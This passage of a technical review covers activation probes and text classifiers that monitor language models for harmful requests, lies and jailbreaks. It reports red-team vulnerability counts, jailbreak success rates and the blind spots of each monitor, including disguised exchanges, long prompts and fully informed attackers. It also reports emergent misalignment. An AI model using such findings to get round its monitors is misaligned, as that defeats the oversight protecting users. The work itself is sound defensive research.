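The same problem affects tools that look for many concepts at once. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of vectors and rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few of them. Researchers label each vector, or feature, with a concept, usually by reading texts in which it is active. If h_t is the hidden state at token t, D the dictionary and z_t the list of how strongly each feature is active, training minimises

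Σ |h_t − D z_t|² + λR(z_t)

where the sum runs over tokens and R penalises using too many features.

Nothing in this formula connects one token to the next. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) shows that minimising it amounts to assuming that features at different tokens are independent and follow the same distribution. It also implies that each token needs about the same number of features, however much text comes before it.

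Lubana and colleagues found that, in two language models, the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in a hidden state. The strength of these correlations varied with position in the text, and later hidden states took more dimensions to describe.

Temporal Feature Analysis, an alternative to ordinary sparse autoencoders, splits each hidden state into a part predictable from context and a new part. Trained on Gemma 2 2B, it reconstructs hidden states about as accurately as ordinary sparse autoencoders do. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, its predictable part scored 0.75 against the slow-changing component of the hidden states, while the ordinary autoencoders scored 0.35 to 0.37. It also parsed sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" turns out to be a verb.

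Assuming that tokens are independent is different from assuming that a feature's meaning is stable. A feature's meaning is stable only if its label is right at every token where the feature is active. Temporal Feature Analysis handles slow-moving context better, but it still uses one dictionary for the whole text, so labels based on short texts could be wrong late in a conversation.

Later findings on how features behave over time are mixed. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a feature's signal remains in the hidden states after the feature has fired. Earlier activations help reconstruct later states, mostly along the same directions in the paper's example of neighbouring tokens. This is some evidence for stability over short distances. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) notes that features for concepts often fire at scattered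 positions, so a method that expects them to change smoothly may miss them too.

### Three explanations of a flipped probe

When a probe starts to score false answers as true, the model may now represent truth along a different direction, with its judgement of the answers unchanged. The probe may also always have tracked something else that used to coincide with truth. Or the model may now treat the false answers as true. These explanations call for different repairs, so tests that can separate them are worth running.

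| If this is what happened | A new probe fitted late in the conversation | The old probe when suspected confounders are reversed | The model when challenged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept moved | Separates true from false along a new direction | Still works in short contexts | Drops the false claim |
| The probe tracked something else | Works if its training data exclude the confounder | Fails, even in short contexts | Drops the false claim |
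| The model's judgement changed | Finds the old direction with the labels reversed | Still works in short contexts | Defends the false claim and reasons from it |

The new probe needs many labelled questions, with some held back for testing, so that it does not just fit chance patterns.

Lampinen and colleagues' results count against one form of the "concept moved" explanation. If the whole factuality direction had rotated, the positions of generic facts along it should have changed too. The representation of the topic alone could still have moved, but their experiments do not include the new probe needed to check. Evidence from other concepts does not suggest continual rotation. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) fits a separate classifier for agreement at each turn of a discussion and finds that the classifiers' directions become more alike as the discussion goes on. *When Cosine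 Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026) finds that the subspace carrying the task information stays in place across turns, though the classes within it become harder to separate in two of three models.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that probes track something other than what they were built to detect. The researchers had three models play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and tested earlier probes for truth, lies and deception. On Llama 3.3 70B, most of these probes had an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.94 when the true answers came from the ordinary assistant and the false ones from the character. But a probe could achieve those scores by detecting the character's instructions. When the researchers placed both answers after the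 same instructions, one probe's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.33, and another's from 0.86 to 0.44.

To find out what the probes were detecting, the researchers made the correct answer break an instruction. For example, a prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to score "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, above "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. Nearly all the earlier probes scored below chance, apparently because they had learned to detect whether an answer followed instructions. The researchers then trained a probe on simple facts, including cases where the instructions call for the wrong answer. This probe scored 0.976 when both answers came after the character's instructions.

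That result shows that a fixed direction can still recover the assistant's usual answer while the model plays someone who denies it. In those cases, the model had kept its original judgement and the probe could still read it. This doesn't settle what happened in the chakras conversation, where the stricter probe flipped even though it had also been trained on reversed answers. Von Klinski and colleagues used single questions and acknowledge that long conversations may differ. They also expect further confounders. On Gemma 4 31B, one earlier probe scored almost perfectly on all three of their tests for known confounders, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the same character's instructions.

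A probe trained on science facts may also miss part of how a model represents truth in other subjects. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes a hypothesis by Ying and colleagues that truth directions range from general to domain-specific. If so, a probe could work on claims about vacuums and planets but be misleading on claims about chakras.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested whether role-playing changes which claims a model represents as true. They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures and used a truth probe to score false claims that the figures would have believed, such as that a luminous ether carries light. They scaled the probe so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1. Fine-tuning the model on a character's answers raised the scores of the period's false beliefs by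 only 0.05. Prompting and in-context examples also changed what the model said much more than how it represented the claims.

They then presented such a false claim as the model's own earlier statement and asked whether it was sure. The models fine-tuned on a character defended 14.2% of these claims, compared with 64.9% of true claims that the character would have accepted, so they did not back down every time they were questioned. When asked a further question whose answer depended on the false claim, they reasoned from it 34.5% of the time.

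Results were very different for models with emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data makes a model misbehave broadly. Their probe scores for claims such as denials of historical atrocities rose by 0.28. They defended 56% of false claims and used 82% as premises in their reasoning. The truth direction had also rotated, to a cosine of about 0.58 with the original, so a model's judgement of what is true and its representation of truth can change together. These changes came from training rather than from a conversation.

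The flips within a conversation most likely happen because the probe tracks which answer is right for the role the model is playing. Lampinen and colleagues interpret them similarly, and the preference probe described earlier also reversed when the model played an evil character. But nobody can rule out a change of judgement without challenging the model in the same conversations. For a monitor, a sensible standard is the one used by Von Klinski and colleagues, who define a lie by what the default assistant would say rather than by what its character would say, because a false claim can harm a user whether or not it is part of a role.

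If the concept's representation moved, the operator needs new probes or recalibration for long conversations. If the probe tracked something else, better training data can correct it before deployment, and the probe can then stay unchanged. If the model's judgement really changed, the problem is harder, because a probe that reads that judgement correctly will raise no alarm. The operator then has to check the model's claims against an outside source or monitor for the drift itself.

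One way to watch for drift is to insert control questions into a copy of the conversation and see whether the answers or probe scores have changed. The questions would have to be about the current topic. After the chakras conversation, Gemma still answered 95% of general factual questions correctly, so checking only those would have shown almost nothing wrong.

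## How well do activation probes work, compared with classifiers that read text?

A probe that misclassifies some long conversations may still be worth running if it catches attacks that other monitors miss, or costs less to catch the same ones. The usual alternative is a text classifier, a second language model that reads the conversation and classifies it as harmful or not. Researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Peking University have all compared the two. Text classifiers are usually somewhat more accurate, but probes are at least ten thousand times cheaper, and using both has given the best results so far.

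### Judging a reply together with its request

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to make such monitoring efficient enough to run on all its traffic. A constitutional classifier is a language model fine-tuned to detect harmful content, using artificial examples that follow a written set of rules (the "constitution"). Here the rules concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

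Anthropic's earlier system had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's reply. Attackers found ways to disguise harmful exchanges so that the prompt and the reply each looked innocent on its own. The disguises also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one disguise and to 49% with another. Because the loss varied so much between attacks, Cunningham and colleagues expected attackers to find others that reduced the model's capability less.

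They replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which judges the reply in context while the model is still writing it. Anthropic paid red-teamers to attack both systems. The red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the old pair and 2 in 226,000 attempts on the exchange classifier, about half the rate. A vulnerability was high-risk if one method obtained answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer. But the exchange classifier used 50% more compute, because a larger model had to read every reply.

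### Training a probe on unfinished replies

To reduce the cost, Cunningham and colleagues trained a linear probe on hidden states that Claude computes anyway. It works like the probe described earlier, except that it reads every layer at once. For each token t, the system joins the hidden states from all the layers into one long vector ψ(t) and computes a score, or logit:

z(t) = w·ψ(t) + b

As before, the sigmoid function turns this into a probability of harm. A positive logit means that harm is more likely than not.

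The probe has to score every token so that the system can stop a reply partway through, but each training exchange is labelled harmful or harmless only as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues changed the usual training in two ways to deal with this.

They average the logit over the last 16 tokens:

z̄(t) = [z(t) + z(t−1) + … + z(t−15)] / 16

If one token scores 8 and the fifteen before it score −2, the average is about −1.4, so a single high-scoring token does not trigger the alarm.

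They also change how much each token counts in the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Ordinary training gives every token equal weight. Suppose two exchanges open with the same ten questions about school chemistry, but one turns into a request for a weapon and is labelled "harmful", while the other stays innocent. On the shared opening, the probe gets identical hidden states with opposite labels, so it minimises its loss by giving these harmless questions a 0.5 probability of being harmful.

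The softmax-weighted loss avoids this problem:

loss = Σ c(t) · BCE(y, sigmoid(z̄(t))), where c(t) = exp(z̄(t)/τ) / Σ exp(z̄(s)/τ)

Here y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. BCE is binary cross-entropy, the usual penalty, which equals −log p if y is 1 and −log(1 − p) if y is 0. The weights c(t) sum to 1 over the exchange, and a smaller τ concentrates them on the highest-scoring positions. Cunningham and colleagues use τ = 1.

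Suppose the harmful exchange has only two positions, an opening with an average logit of −4 and a harmful continuation with +3. The opening has a penalty of 4.02, because the probe scores it as harmless but the exchange is labelled harmful. The continuation has a penalty of 0.05. With equal weights, the loss would be 2.03, and training would push up the score of the harmless opening. With softmax weights of 0.0009 and 0.9991, the loss is only 0.05, and training barely changes the opening's score.

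In a harmless exchange, the same weights increase the loss from a false alarm. If one of two positions reached +3 and the other stayed at −4, the loss would be 3.05, compared with 1.53 under equal weighting. The larger penalty suits a monitor that runs during the reply, because a single alarm blocks the rest of the reply.

Once the probe is in use, a running average replaces the 16-token window:

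m(t) = α·z(t) + (1 − α)·m(t−1)

where α is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The system then needs to store only one number between tokens.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 stored exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had not used for training. They set each monitor's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe. It did better than a small text classifier and almost as well as one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless science questions. Probes that read fewer layers did worse, as did probes trained without the averaging or the softmax weights.

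### Combining a probe with a text classifier

In the production system, the probe decides which exchanges a text classifier needs to read. If the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and combines the two logits:

z_final = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the combined score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25. With a final threshold of 0, the system would let the exchange through. The text classifier can therefore overrule a false alarm, but it can't catch an attack that the probe scored too low to escalate, because it never reads that exchange. This is a reason to set the escalation threshold low, which the operator can do because escalating an exchange doesn't mean refusing it.

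Anthropic ran this cascade on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, where it scored live exchanges without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the text classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, which it would otherwise have refused. Cunningham and colleagues do not report what share of these flags were correct, which depends partly on how rare real attacks are.

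Red-teamers then spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. Nobody found a method that made the model answer all eight questions with at least half as much detail as an unprotected model. The table compares the four systems that Anthropic tested.

| System tested by Cunningham and colleagues | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Production traffic refused |
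|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small, then large exchange classifier | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe plus text classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The last system uses much less compute than the others, but the evidence that it is also the most robust is weak. If it had been exactly as vulnerable as the cascade of two text classifiers, red-teamers would have found 1.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about half the time. A bounty programme can also miss vulnerabilities that better-equipped attackers find. Experts working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools.

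Cunningham and colleagues say that the production system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. That does not establish which safeguards Anthropic uses for its later models.

### Where the savings come from

Cunningham and colleagues use Gemma 3 27B, which they take to have 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state, to illustrate how much computation a probe needs. A probe that reads every layer performs one multiplication and one addition for each number, so it needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. A text classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token. Even if the model had twice as many layers and each hidden state were twice as long, the classifier would still need about 5,000 times as many operations as the probe.

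If such a classifier read 5.5% of the traffic, the average cost per token would be

377,000 + 0.055 × 8,000,000,000 ≈ 440 million operations

which is about an eighteenth of the cost of reading everything. This assumes that escalated exchanges are of average length.

The probe accounts for less than 0.1% of that total, so simplifying it would save almost no computation. Halving the escalation rate would halve the total. Even a probe that used 100 times as much computation would reduce the total if it lowered the escalation rate from 5.5% to 4.5%, because it would add 37 million operations and remove 80 million. Saving computation is therefore not a strong reason to insist on the simplest possible probe.

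The same calculation explains why the probe cascade uses less compute than the cascade of two text classifiers. The small text classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and escalated about 10% of traffic, so the average was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the large classifier's compute. The probe uses almost no compute and escalated 5.5% of traffic, so the average was about 0.055, roughly an eighth as much. Cunningham and colleagues report the same eightfold reduction.

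### Long inputs and Google's probes

In Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, a probe's performance depended heavily on how it combined its token scores. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts and tested some of them on prompts of up to about a million tokens, mostly computer code. The simplest probe, which averages the scores of all tokens, missed 99.13% of the requests in these long prompts.

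Averaging fails when harmless tokens far outnumber harmful ones. Suppose each harmful token scores 10 and each harmless token scores −1. A prompt with 100 of each has an average of 4.5, well above zero. If the same 100 harmful tokens appear in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 it would be without them.

Using the highest token score instead solves this problem but makes false alarms more likely on long prompts. If each token in a harmless prompt independently had a one-in-a-million chance of a high score, a 200-token prompt would cause a false alarm 0.02% of the time, and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time. One probe that used the maximum score caught every long-context attack but also flagged 82.14% of harmless long prompts.

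The design that Kramár and colleagues selected is a compromise. It moves a window of ten tokens along the prompt and computes an average within each window, with learned weights that favour the more informative tokens. Its final score is that of the highest-scoring window:

score = max over windows of [Σ a(j)·v(j) / Σ a(j)]

where v(j) is the score for token j and a(j) is its weight. (The actual probe has ten sets of these weights and scores.) A harmful sentence can fill a window however long the prompt is, while the neighbours of a single odd token usually dilute it. This probe missed only 3.03% of long-context attacks and flagged 1.23% of harmless long prompts.

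Training on long prompts also works. An attention probe, which computes one weighted average over the whole prompt, missed 87.88% of long-context attacks after training on short prompts and 1.34% after training on long ones. But training on long prompts cost 22 times as much. Google's AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve a score, tried about 2,500 probe designs and also produced designs based on maximum scores. The best of these designs performed about as well as the selected probe.

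The table compares the selected probe with the averaging probe and with two Gemini models that read the text of each prompt. The overall error gives most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic.

| Error rate in the tests by Kramár and colleagues | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-context attacks missed | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% | 13.42% |
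| Multi-turn attacks missed | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% | 20.85% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% | 10.64% |
| Prompts rewritten by Gemini missed | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% | 33.87% |
| False alarms on short, innocent security questions | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% | 6.71% |
| False alarms on short, ordinary prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Overall weighted error | 6.18% | 2.64% | 2.04% | 2.21% |

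The selected probe does better than both Gemini models on known jailbreaks and long prompts, and worse on attacks that build up over several turns. Its training data may partly explain this, since only 41 of the 3,175 training examples were multi-turn attacks. On the rewritten prompts, it missed about twice as many as Flash did. The Gemini models had a disadvantage too, because they received only an instruction describing what to look for, while the probe had thousands of labelled examples. (Eight other instructions did not help significantly.)

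Google's cascade uses the text model differently from Anthropic's. It accepts the probe's classification when the score is very low or very high, and sends the rest to a Gemini model. When Gemini Flash classified 8% of prompts, the cascade made fewer weighted errors than either the probe or Flash alone. A cheaper setting also did better than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Sending more prompts to Flash eventually made the results worse, which suggests that the probe classified some of them more accurately. But the error bars are wide and overlap for most settings, so the exact ranking is uncertain. The tests also covered only prompts, not the replies that a streaming monitor would have to stop.

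### A matched comparison

Anthropic and Google tested their own systems on private data, using different kinds of text classifier. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) made a more controlled comparison using public models in *When Do Model Internals Help?*. They trained four probes on layer 48 of Qwen2.5-32B, an open chat model, using 20,000 labelled exchanges. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter text monitor on the same number of exchanges from the same source. They also tested Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B, a safety classifier, without further training. They then ran all the monitors on responses that Qwen2.5-32B had given under two known jailbreaks.

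On complete responses, the best probe, which averages over all tokens, had an AUROC of 0.982, and Qwen3Guard had 0.996. This small difference can matter more at a particular threshold. Guan and colleagues set thresholds that aimed for a 1% false alarm rate. The rolling probe, which uses the highest average over any 16 tokens, and the fine-tuned text monitor then both caught 92.8% of harmful responses, but the probe flagged 6.8% of safe ones and the text monitor only 0.2%. These rates are imprecise because Guan and colleagues had only 51 safe responses for setting the thresholds, too few to aim for 1% exactly.

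They also tested the monitors while a response was still in progress. The table shows how often each monitor raised an alarm at some point, and how far into the response the first alarm typically came.

| Monitor tested by Guan and colleagues | AUROC on complete responses | Harmful responses caught while streaming | Median position of first alarm | Safe responses flagged while streaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
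| Averaging probe | 0.982 | 90.8% | 29.1% of the way through | 8.1% |
| Rolling probe | 0.971 | 91.3% | 14.3% | 1.7% |
| Fine-tuned 7B text monitor | 0.995 | 57.5% | 15.8% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3Guard, 4B | 0.996 | 94.8% | 3.4% | 5.8% |

The fine-tuned text monitor was almost perfect on complete responses but poor on partial ones, probably because it was trained only on complete responses. Qwen3Guard caught the largest share of harmful responses and raised the alarm earliest. The rolling probe had the fewest false alarms, about 3 on the 172 safe responses, compared with about 10 for Qwen3Guard. Guan and colleagues did not check whether alarms came before the harmful content, so even an early alarm may have come too late.

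The difference in computation is much larger than the difference in accuracy. By one estimate, Qwen3Guard needs about 760,000 times as much extra computation as the rolling probe, if the probe can reuse hidden states from the model that wrote the response.

### Preventing harm and catching it afterwards

Guan and colleagues also compared four ways of making a model refuse, using the same 5,406 pairs of safe and unsafe responses for each. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is an output-level method that trains a model to prefer the safer of two responses. The other three methods steer the model's hidden states. Two of them add a fixed vector to the hidden states. The third, flow steering, uses a small neural network to move hidden states from regions typical of unsafe responses towards those typical of safe ones.

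DPO worked best. Averaged over three models, it reduced the success rate of one known jailbreak from 41.1% to 2.7%. Flow steering reduced it to 30.8%, and the fixed vectors had almost no effect. Both DPO and flow steering raised the share of harmless requests that the models refused from 20.5% to 28%. Flow steering worked better than DPO when good data were scarce. With 200 carefully filtered pairs, a second jailbreak succeeded against a 1.5-billion-parameter model 27.4% of the time under flow steering and 33.5% under DPO. With all 5,406 pairs, it succeeded 25.6% of the time under flow steering and 0.3% under DPO.

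Fine-tuning with no harmful purpose was enough to remove most of the safety that DPO had added. After the researchers fine-tuned the models on 20,000 ordinary instructions, the first jailbreak succeeded against the DPO models 43.6% of the time, compared with 73.5% for the original models after the same fine-tuning.

A monitor could compensate for this loss. In the 14-billion-parameter DPO model, fine-tuning raised the average success rate of the two jailbreaks from 5.8% to 50.0%. When Guan and colleagues replaced every response flagged by the rolling probe with a refusal, the rate fell to 4.2%. Refusals of harmless requests rose only from 10.8% to 12.4%. Asking the model to write a safe version of each flagged response worked equally well.

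In this experiment, Guan and colleagues fed each finished response through a separate Qwen2.5-32B model that had not been fine-tuned, and applied the probe to that model's hidden states. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a probe inside the fine-tuned model would have worked, because the changes that had weakened that model were absent from the second one. Running a second model also removed the probe's advantage of needing little extra compute. In a similar test on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, blocking with Qwen3Guard was at least as effective. The result supports checking responses after generation, which either kind of monitor can do, although the attackers did not adapt to the monitor.

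### Do hidden states add information or only save money?

Probes may catch things that the available text classifiers miss, although a capable enough text classifier could in principle match a probe.

Cunningham and colleagues found some evidence that they do. On red-team exchanges, the probe's scores had a lower rank correlation with those of the Haiku-based classifier than the scores of two text classifiers had with each other. Averaging the logits of the probe and the Haiku-based classifier also reduced the attack success rate far more than averaging those of the two text classifiers. (They chose the weights on the same data they used for the test, which flatters the combinations slightly, but equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and the Haiku-based classifier.)

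The low correlation may also be due to the difference in models. The probe read hidden states from Claude Sonnet 4, while the text classifiers came from Haiku 4.5 and a smaller internal model. The probe may have made different errors because it used a different and more capable model, not because hidden states contain information that the text lacks. Its training labels also came from a text classifier fine-tuned from Sonnet 4, although labels from the ordinary pipeline worked about equally well. A fairer test would combine the Haiku-based classifier with that Sonnet-based text classifier and check whether the improvement is as large.

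If a model's hidden states contain special information about its own mistakes, a probe on them should beat a probe on another model that only reads the text. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) tested this in *External Observers May See More Clearly*. They trained classifiers to find the exact token at which a hallucination (a false or unsupported statement) begins in text written by Mistral 7B. One set of classifiers used Mistral's own hidden states, and the other used those of SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model that was given Mistral's text.

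The classifiers were scored by PR-AUC, which is higher when a classifier finds more of the true cases with fewer false alarms. Random guessing would score about 0.005. The best classifier on SmolLM2's states scored 0.242, and the best on Mistral's own states scored 0.221. SmolLM2, the outside model, has about a quarter as many parameters as Mistral, so greater size cannot explain its higher score.

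This evidence against special access is preliminary, because the test set contained only 57 tokens at which a hallucination began and Gupta and Buscaldi trained each classifier only once. The outside model did better with the three designs that enforce a consistent sequence of labels, but worse with two simpler ones. Hallucination also differs from harmfulness, because a model might not have made something up if its hidden states had indicated that it was doing so.

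Guan and colleagues found a similar hint when they tried to predict, before a small reasoning model answered, whether its answer would be harmful. They used 1,250 responses with their chains of thought. The best probe, applied to another model's hidden states as it read the reasoning, had an AUROC of 0.696, and the fine-tuned text monitor had 0.672 when given the same reasoning. When they compared different responses to the same prompt, which removes the effect of some prompts being more dangerous than others, the text monitors did better than the best probe, with AUROCs of 0.708 and 0.798 against 0.611. The written reasoning therefore contained at least as much usable evidence as the probes extracted. Because the hidden states came from another model, the probes could not detect anything the reasoning model computed without writing it down.

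For harmful requests and replies, the main advantage of probes over text classifiers is that they use less compute, though there is also some evidence that the two make different mistakes. The saving also has a safety benefit, because an operator can check every token with a probe and use the remaining compute to run a stronger classifier on suspicious cases. None of these comparisons tested a model whose text leaves out its intentions.

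## Can a monitor follow hidden states across layers and tokens?

Many monitors read only one hidden state, at the last token of the prompt. This takes little compute, and that state ought to reflect the whole request. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) tested probes that read this state in three open chat models. The probes, trained on plain harmful and harmless prompts, caught about 95% of new harmful requests but far fewer when known jailbreaks surrounded the same requests.

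Doda then tried a trajectory monitor, which uses the sequence of hidden states across layers or tokens. Representation Trajectory Verification and Manifold Trajectory Kinetics are also trajectory monitors. The harmless questions in the table come from XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous.

| Share of prompts flagged in Doda's tests | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
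| Plain harmful requests, last-token probe | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| The same requests in jailbreaks, last-token probe | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Harmless questions, last-token probe | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |
| The same requests in jailbreaks, trajectory monitor | 98.1% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Harmless questions, trajectory monitor | 9.5% | 15.0% | 6.0% |

Lowering the probe's threshold would catch more jailbreaks but flag even more harmless questions. A larger probe did not reliably help either. The probe first reduces each hidden state to 64 numbers, and raising this to 1,024 improved jailbreak detection from 72.2% to 78.0% on Llama but reduced it from 63.6% to 55.7% on OLMo 3.

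Doda also measured how much of the difference between missed jailbreaks and ordinary harmless prompts the probe could register. If d is the average hidden state of the missed jailbreaks minus that of the harmless prompts, and Π projects a vector onto the 64 dimensions that the probe reads, the share is

E(d) = |Πd|² / |d|²

On Llama this share was 3.5%, compared with 9.0% for the ordinary difference between harmful and harmless prompts and about 1.6% for a random direction (64 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions). The missed jailbreaks differed from harmless prompts at the last token, but mostly in ways the probe had not learned to detect.

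### Evidence at earlier tokens

Doda next applied the same probes to every token of the prompt. The exact words of the harmful request could be located in 279 of the missed jailbreaks. In all of them, the probe scored above its threshold somewhere in those words but below it at the last token. On Llama, the highest score within the request averaged 0.998, compared with 0.174 at the last token. The probe seems to have been able to detect the harm earlier in the prompt but not at the end.

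This evidence is weaker than it seems, because harmless questions also had high scores at some token. On Llama, their highest scores also averaged 0.998. An alarm that went off at any high-scoring token flagged every jailbreak and every harmless question. Doda trained the probes only on last tokens, so the probes' scores at other tokens may not measure harm.

The trajectory monitor instead compares the whole sequence with typical ones. It reduces each hidden state to 64 numbers and uses two hidden Markov models, one fitted to harmful prompts and one to harmless prompts. A hidden Markov model treats a sequence as switching between a few unobserved conditions (two in this case), each with its own typical range of values. For a prompt of T tokens with reduced states z, the score is

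score = (1/T) · [log p_harm(z) − log p_benign(z)]

A higher score means the sequence looks more like the harmful training prompts. Doda set the threshold using only plain prompts, yet the monitor caught 652 of the 696 jailbreaks that the probes missed across the three models.

Part of this improvement may come from detecting the jailbreak's framing. Doda did not check this by putting harmless requests into the same jailbreaks. Prompt length may also contribute, because jailbreaks add text around a request and longer prompts tended to score somewhat higher within most of the test sets. Doda presents the method as a diagnostic tool, not a finished monitor.

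### Following one token through the layers

A monitor can also follow a single token as it passes from layer to layer. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *HERALD*, do this with a pattern they call Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics. At each layer l, they compute the cosine similarity between the last token's hidden state and a harm direction v(l):

p(l) = h(l)·v(l) / (|h(l)| |v(l)|)

They fit a separate direction at each layer, so the direction can rotate from one layer to the next. They use linear discriminant analysis, which starts from the difference between the average harmful and harmless states and gives less weight to dimensions that vary a lot among prompts of the same class.

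Mohammad and Bayazıt report that harmful prompts start near 0, rise steadily through the middle layers and end at about 0.4 or more, while harmless prompts stay around 0. Invented values for a 32-layer model might look like this:

| Layer | 4 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p(l), harmful prompt | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| p(l), harmless prompt | 0.03 | −0.04 | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.04 |

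The harmful prompt's curve rises at every step, by 0.43 in total. The harmless prompt's curve alternates between falling and rising, and ends only 0.01 higher than it began. HERALD summarises each curve in seven numbers, including its final value, its total rise, how consistently it rises and the layer at which it first passes a threshold. A neural network with 288 parameters then classifies the prompt. The extra computation is about three millionths of what the model needs to process the prompt, and the result is available before the reply begins.

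Mohammad and Bayazıt trained HERALD on one dataset and tested it on eight, using four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They report F1, a score out of 100 that falls with both missed cases and false alarms. HERALD averaged 84.7 to 89.3, depending on the model, and the best of four text classifiers averaged 87.8. On a set of adversarial jailbreaks, HERALD scored 92.1 to 98.4 and beat the best text classifier, which scored 96.9, on only one of the four models. They do not give false alarm rates, so it is unclear how HERALD would perform when harmful prompts are rare.

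The shape of the curve adds little to its final value. On three models, a classifier that used only the final value scored 84.4 to 87.8, and adding the other six numbers raised the score by 1.5 to 1.9 points. Classifiers that used curves along random directions still scored 76.9 to 79.9. Much of the difference between the test prompts therefore appears along arbitrary directions, and may not be a difference in harmfulness.

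Mohammad and Bayazıt also read only the last token, where Doda's probes failed. On Llama 3.1 8B, F1 fell from 86.3 to 81.5 when 200 harmless tokens followed the request. Following the last token through every layer does not fully recover a signal that has weakened by the end of the prompt.

### Combining layers with different blind spots

Liu, He and colleagues (*Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, USENIX Security 2026) trained a probe on every layer and tested each one on harmful prompts reworded in various ways. Different rewordings got past the probes on different layers, and no single probe caught all of them. Their monitor, Sentinel, selects five to eight layers whose probes are accurate but make different mistakes. It joins the last-token hidden states from those layers and applies one small classifier to the result, without describing the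 curve the states follow across layers.

Across six models and four test sets, Sentinel's average accuracy ranged from 90.5% to 93.7%, compared with 58.3% for Llama Guard 3, a text classifier with 8 billion parameters. Sentinel takes about 50 milliseconds per prompt. Its 91% accuracy on a separate collection of jailbreaks is the share it flagged, so a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The main comparison does not include false alarm rates.

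The training data also make it hard to tell how general the result is. The harmful examples were 1,000 sexually explicit image descriptions, and the harmless ones were 1,000 descriptions of scenes at home. Three of the four main test sets also consist of prompts for image generators. On the fourth, which includes tweets and other harmful text, Sentinel's AUROC was only 0.60 to 0.78.

Liu, He and colleagues also tested attackers who knew everything about the monitor. These attackers always got past a version that used one layer, and got past the full version up to 58% of the time. Using several layers clearly helped, but their conclusion that such attacks are effectively infeasible is too strong.

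### Following the reply as it grows

A jailbreak prompt can look harmless, but a useful answer to it eventually has to contain the harmful material. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, therefore monitor hidden states while the model writes its reply. They first use 8,000 harmless and 10,000 malicious instructions to define a benign and a harmful region at each of eight selected layers. Each region has a centre μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely its hidden states spread in each direction. For a hidden state z, reduced to fewer dimensions, they compute

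d = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

risk = d_benign − d_harmful

where d is a squared distance that counts for less in directions where the region is wide. The risk is positive when the state is closer to the harmful region.

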